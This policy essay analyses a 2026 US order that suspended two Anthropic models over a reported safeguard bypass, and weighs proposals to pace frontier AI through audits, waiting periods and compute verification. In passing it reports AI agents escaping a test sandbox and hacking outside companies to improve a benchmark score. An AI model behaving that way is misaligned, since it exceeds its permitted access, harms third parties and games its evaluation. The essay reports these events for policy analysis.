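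On 26 June a second letter allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The letter also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

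### The terms of the return

Neither side has published a list of formal conditions. Lutnick wrote in his second letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, but he did not explain how the company had resolved the original concern.

Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It says the classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised to let the government test major new models and their safeguards before release, to report serious bypasses quickly and to provide computing power for joint research.

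It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale is based on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the Amazon finding was.

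### Whether a prompt from abroad is an export

American export law covers software and technical information as well as goods. An export usually means sending a controlled item out of the country, which includes emailing a controlled design to someone in Paris. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in California, that is a "deemed export" to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.

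When someone in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5 on an American server, the weights stay there and the user receives only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a release, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS, which writes the export rules, explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would also hardly be needed if the law already covered such use. The government has a much stronger case for controlling foreign employees' access to the weights.

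The government could argue that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because the model's answers allow distillation. The Harvard essay counters this by comparing the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work out the source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a stronger argument. Users clearly receive a model's answers, and an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled hacking tool. But the letter restricted whole models and did not specify which controlled tools they would help to build.

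The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for applying that rule to every foreigner. The government has often used private letters of this kind to restrict chip sales, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, those letters concerned particular customers.

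On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It had been building Fable 5 into its legal software and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion argued no existing export category covers access to a model on someone else's servers. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No court has settled whether the order was legal, so the government could try the same legal theory again.

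### Safety measure or retaliation

The letter gave no details of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the bypass could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. In July, Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, defended the brief restrictions as a way to keep infrastructure safe, as reported by Seth (2026) in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*.

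Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. It said that holding every company to this standard would halt nearly all new releases, since no company can make a model immune to every bypass. This answer is good if the government objected only to the bypass, but weaker if Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix it. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter, with safeguards against political favouritism.

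Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and whether the department had followed the public-notice process the law requires for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

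Some observers suspected that the June order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Two days after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever", Fortune (2026) reported. In August a federal court ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

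That ruling makes the suspicion more reasonable, but it concerned another department's decision. The warning also came from one of Anthropic's investors, and the government soon asked OpenAI to limit a release too, although it had ordered Anthropic rather than asking. The public evidence does not show whether hostility affected the decision, the choice of such a severe measure, or neither.

### What happened to customers and to Chinese models

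The clearest effect was that customers in the United States and abroad lost access to both models. Companies also had to find every program that used the models automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that internal tools could pass a foreign employee's requests to a restricted model without anyone intending it.

Nobody seems to have measured the order's total harm. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened allies' cyber defences, but gave no figures. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar orders could recur and seriously harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies have to disclose such risks, and the warning does not report any lost sales.

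Competitors used the order in their marketing. China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model that no border could cut off. Japan's Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) present these releases as responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day.

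Graylin and Rosenwasser also predict that foreigners will turn to Chinese models because Washington has shown that access to American ones can end without warning. They cite OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of use in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth cannot have resulted from the June order. The 19-week Chinese lead over American models there also began in about late April. In *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, Kitson (2026) names Coinbase, Shopify and other companies that use Chinese models, but these companies were trying to cut costs. The order may have strengthened the trend, but nobody has separated its effect from that of price.

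### How much delay the order could buy

Anthropic gave the task from the Amazon report to eight other models, and all eight, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration of an attack. If these tests are right, the order did not delay anyone who wanted the ability that had alarmed the government. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests.

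The order could have delayed someone who would otherwise have found a more serious bypass that opened up most of what Mythos 5 can do. Nobody was known to have found one by 30 June. If there was a 10% chance that attackers would have had such a bypass throughout the 18 days, the expected delay was 1.8 days, while legitimate users lost all 18. For the order to break even, keeping attackers out for a day would have to be worth ten times as much as a day of legitimate use, before counting the reactions of allies and rivals.

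That is possible, because a successful attack on a power grid could do great damage and most users could use Opus 4.8 instead. But Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that the order also stopped some defensive uses.

The order achieved even less against Chinese developers. Anthropic already barred them, and those with fraudulent accounts lost at most 18 days of copying. The order also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models. Rozenshtein notes that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

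Narrower measures would probably have protected the public about as well. Anthropic could have sent all of Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready and kept Fable 5 available for other work. If Anthropic had refused, officials could have demanded only that change, though their legal power to do so is also uncertain. The order did not need to include Mythos 5, because a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave nothing new to partners who already had Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Nationality was also a poor test of danger, since the letter itself would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access.

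The government had about a day to judge an alarming report, so a halt of a few days to check the claim would have been reasonable, especially if Anthropic had refused to act. The case for continuing the halt was much weaker once tests showed that older models could do the same thing.

### Review before release

Before the June letter, an executive order of 2 June had already created a voluntary process for government review of new models. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe it as a 30-day cybersecurity review before release, with details due by 1 August. After 12 June, companies had a stronger reason to take part. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step, and Axios reported that the company considered such reviews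 unsustainable. On 30 June Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its models, and in September six companies signed a voluntary accord that includes audits.

These arrangements leave the government with few options between a request and a shutdown. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical limits in a temporary export category, so that every developer would know which models cause concern. That would be fairer than a private letter to one company, but it would still depend on the doubtful idea that using a model is an export.

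Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of advanced models. The agency would have its own emergency powers and remedies proportionate to the problem, treat all developers alike, and eventually recognise allies' reviews. Rasser answers the objection that industry or politicians would capture such an agency by arguing that the existing system is already open to capture, because one company's untested claim led the government to shut down another's product. This is persuasive as a criticism of the June order, but an agency would have to test claims within days to do better.

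Supporters of light regulation fear that compulsory review would let China catch up. Graylin and Rosenwasser answer that China also requires a security assessment before any public AI service opens, and that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025 without stopping the industry's rapid progress. This shows that compulsory review can coexist with fast development, but it is weaker evidence of how burdensome an American review would be, because the Chinese system also enforces political limits on content and may test for dangerous hacking abilities less thoroughly than an American one would.

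## Attempts in 2026 to slow development itself

Government review before release does not stop a developer from building the next model. During 2026, several AI companies and many of their staff also asked for slower development. By early December, these requests had led to two voluntary agreements, some steps by Anthropic alone, and a proposal for a law. The US government had set no limit on how fast AI could be developed.

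### What became of earlier promises to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. The revised policy provided for a delay only if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

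In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. That version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

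Such a clause makes a promise conditional on what rivals do, which suits an assurance game. A firm that promises without an exception risks holding back alone, and what happened to Anthropic's pledge suggests that firms may not keep unconditional promises for long. But if every firm has an exception, one careless developer could give all the others a reason to loosen their safeguards.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives another reason to keep company rules flexible. He writes that a fixed list of requirements can use up most of a company's compliance work on items that turn out to matter little, while missing some of the largest dangers. That is a good reason to revise the list, but a weaker reason to give up the pause that was meant to enforce it. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it possible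 to build AI safely. Outsiders could not tell when that promise applied, because it depends on what the company believes.

OpenAI paused its own training in the summer of 2026 after an accident. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

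### The July letter and the September call

A week after that disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later listed 1,171. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

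The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" that could slow development across the whole frontier if necessary. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The stated reason is that AI may soon automate AI research, and progress could then outpace people's ability to control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

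John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines signed the letter partly because it helps create common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Such knowledge would help in an assurance game, but the letter is equally consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, because it does not show that a signer's employer would hold back if its rivals did.

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Two things changed his mind about slowing down. AI progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over computers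 across the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically powerful would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

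*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the call. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed it. Their support is evidence that leaders of rival companies want a joint slowdown, though a company gives up much less by praising a slowdown than by starting one.

### The White House accord

The White House took up outside checks but not a slower pace. On 29 September executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

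| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that these controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| 4 | A committee of independent directors | Receive reports from the other three and make sure problems are fixed |

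These layers could reveal that a company is ignoring its own rules, but they do not give an auditor the power to slow the company down. The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements, although it says that laws might eventually include its measures. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and those meetings could become a place to discuss the pace of development.

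Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also praised working with the companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

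In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) notes that the New York Times reported on the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, it gives reason to doubt that companies can police themselves. The fourth layer might catch this kind of failure if the directors are willing to overrule the executives.

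### Talks with China and the Paris Call

Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States in September. Fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But by 2 October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

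A hotline could still be useful. If American AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident before Beijing retaliated. This would make the race less dangerous but wouldn't slow it, because neither government would have to reveal how fast its companies are moving.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call may help its signers learn from each other's incidents, but it does little about the race between the United States and China.

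### Amodei's plan for a law

On 30 November Amodei proposed the outline of an American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and he expects great benefits from it. In June Anthropic had become the first leading laboratory to call for a mechanism for a globally coordinated pause. The two positions are compatible if the mechanism is for emergencies, but they show that what Amodei calls pacing is far from a halt.

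The law would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. In June Amodei had asked only for a power over deployment, so the November plan goes further.

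How often the government would use this power depends on the threshold. A confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals, which Politico obtained in October, would have blocked only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*.

The plan also includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. A company that develops a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

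Anthropic took steps of its own at the same time. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, a step that restricts access without slowing development.

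### How much time the waits would gain

A wait delays research by less than its own length, because staff can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes research 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. During a 75-day wait, the company does as much research as it could have done in 60 days with the new model, so it loses 15 days. With a 14-day wait, it loses less than three days. The loss is larger if models improve more between generations. If the previous model doubles the speed of research and the new one quadruples it, the company loses over 37 days during a 75-day wait.

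Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated the effects with a much more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |
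| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

The estimates are very uncertain. The figures for the longer wait also generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The proposed law covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid some of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

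In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Both may be right, because a company can lose customers during a six-week delay while its researchers keep improving the methods that will go into the AI model.

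According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic used the delay to put more staff on security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number alone does not show how serious the issues were, but protecting a model's weights before training begins is a clear use for a delay.

Critics who want AI development to stop consider these attempts far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down a little. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add at most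 12 weeks, and less if research continued with older models.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Sacks has called the alarm about AI "a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) and suspects a political ploy by large companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also objects that a company that wants to slow down can do so without Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

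He is right about a single company, and Anthropic's steps in November partly meet the challenge. But Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone and adopted 14 days for Anthropic alone. The Straits Times attributes such differences to pressure from investors and competitors. Companies may well need the government's help to slow down together, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

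Sacks also called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators could have this effect, because they cost a company with huge revenues proportionately less than a new one. The waiting period helps competitors if it applies only to models well ahead of the rest, because a follower could keep using its own best model while the leader waited.

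Amodei's other positions also count against the suspicion. Companies that want protection often ask for a single federal law that overrides state laws and shields them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei opposing both. Amodei thinks states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that complied with the law should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

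Karpf argues instead that the company currently winning the race should not decide how fast everyone may go. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, so the argument supports a limit under public control. Amodei's plan would give the government the power to block models, but its details, such as the length of the wait, still come from a company that would have to obey them.

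The proposals have little political support so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they were poorly received outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders did say, around the same time, that laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. But on 29 November, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited its latest Gemini model's progress to self-improvement, which Amodei wanted to slow.

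### Seeking a longer lead and a slower frontier

American companies and officials also fear that slowing down would give China the lead. Amodei wants to prevent this by holding China back at the same time. In June he called for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and in November he backed three bills for this purpose. Mowshowitz summarises his reply to the objection as an argument that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

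The estimates support his position if the slowdown is modest. If the American lead is 4 to 9 months and strict chip controls would add 1.5 to 3.5 months, the lead could reach 5.5 to 12.5 months. By Lifland's estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up 2 to 5 months of it. In the worst case, the United States would still be about two weeks ahead.

The slowdown of a year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would be much harder to carry out without losing the lead. The largest of these leads would barely cover one year, and a two-year slowdown would leave the United States almost a year behind if China did not slow down too. Anthropic's goal of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 would cover most of that slowdown, but there is little evidence that chip controls alone can produce such a lead.

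If American progress slowed, China might slow somewhat too, because its companies would have less to copy. A four-month slowdown might then reduce the American lead by only two or three months. However, Anthropic also wants to stop the copying. If it succeeded, the lead would grow, but Chinese progress would depend less on American progress, so each month of slowdown would reduce the lead by more.

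Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so it requires an agreement with China. In Lifland's view, the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. The United States should resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Lifland thus accepts restrictions as a fallback, whereas Amodei wants to keep them in place during talks.

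The order matters because China cannot tell from chip controls whether the United States plans to spend the extra months of lead on safety or on winning. A visible American slowdown would help China tell the difference, but China could also take advantage of it. Each side would like the other to take the first risk, as with the Baruch Plan in 1946.

Anthropic faces a similar problem among American companies. Amodei argues that it can set an example that competitors follow, which he calls a "race to the top". He writes that when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, other companies become more interested in that practice. He also admits that Anthropic has more of this influence when it leads, and that staying ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic thereby encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better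 safety practices. A longer lead over China is compatible with slower progress at the frontier, but a company that also needs to lead its American rivals has less room to slow down.

### What someone would have to check

To trust a waiting period, companies would need to know when a rival finished a new model, how capable it was and whether researchers were already using it. Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but, as Amodei wrote in September, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator who works inside the company is much harder to mislead because they can look at internal records and speak to staff.

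Lifland would prefer a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research. The alternative is to block a model until its developer has made it safe enough, but the science of assessing a model's risks is too weak to avoid disputed judgements. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, and the common rule in Gan's model also limits it.

Even so, the accounts would have to be fairly complete. A company with 300,000 chips has 27 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter. If its records left out 1% of them, 270,000 chip-days would be missing. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months, or roughly 120,000 chip-days, so the missing amount could cover two training runs of that size. A run on 50,000 chips for the whole quarter would take 4.5 million chip-days, a sixth of the total, and would be much harder to hide.

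Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Reinforcement learning can look much like answering customers' questions from the outside. Inspectors could not tell the two apart from electricity use alone, so they would need access to the company's software records.

Few of these checks exist in December 2026:

| To check | Among American companies | Between the United States and China |
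|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Some companies report to the government on chips they use abroad, but nobody publishes accounts of how much each company uses for AI research | Each side can study satellite images and trade records |
| Training runs | METR's evaluators work with Anthropic, and the accord's signers have promised outside audits | No agreed checks |
| Internal capabilities | METR has published findings about Anthropic, and some companies let the government test models before release | Each side can test only models that the other's companies make available |

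METR's work shows that outside evaluators can learn about a company's pace of development and publish what they find. In November, it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. If every American frontier company allowed such evaluations, each would have better evidence about whether the others were holding back. The accord's audits may be a step toward this, but they are meant to assess safety controls, not speed.

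Checks between states are much harder. Observers could count the battleships of the 1920s from outside, but a government checking a rival's AI models would need access to the rival's laboratories, where inspectors might learn valuable secrets. Checking a limit on computing power would require less access.

Chip controls make even that harder, because owners of smuggled chips in China have good reason to hide them. For an inspection agreement to work, governments would have to find those chips or persuade their owners to declare them, perhaps by promising not to punish past smuggling. The United States would then have to accept that China could keep chips it was never supposed to have.
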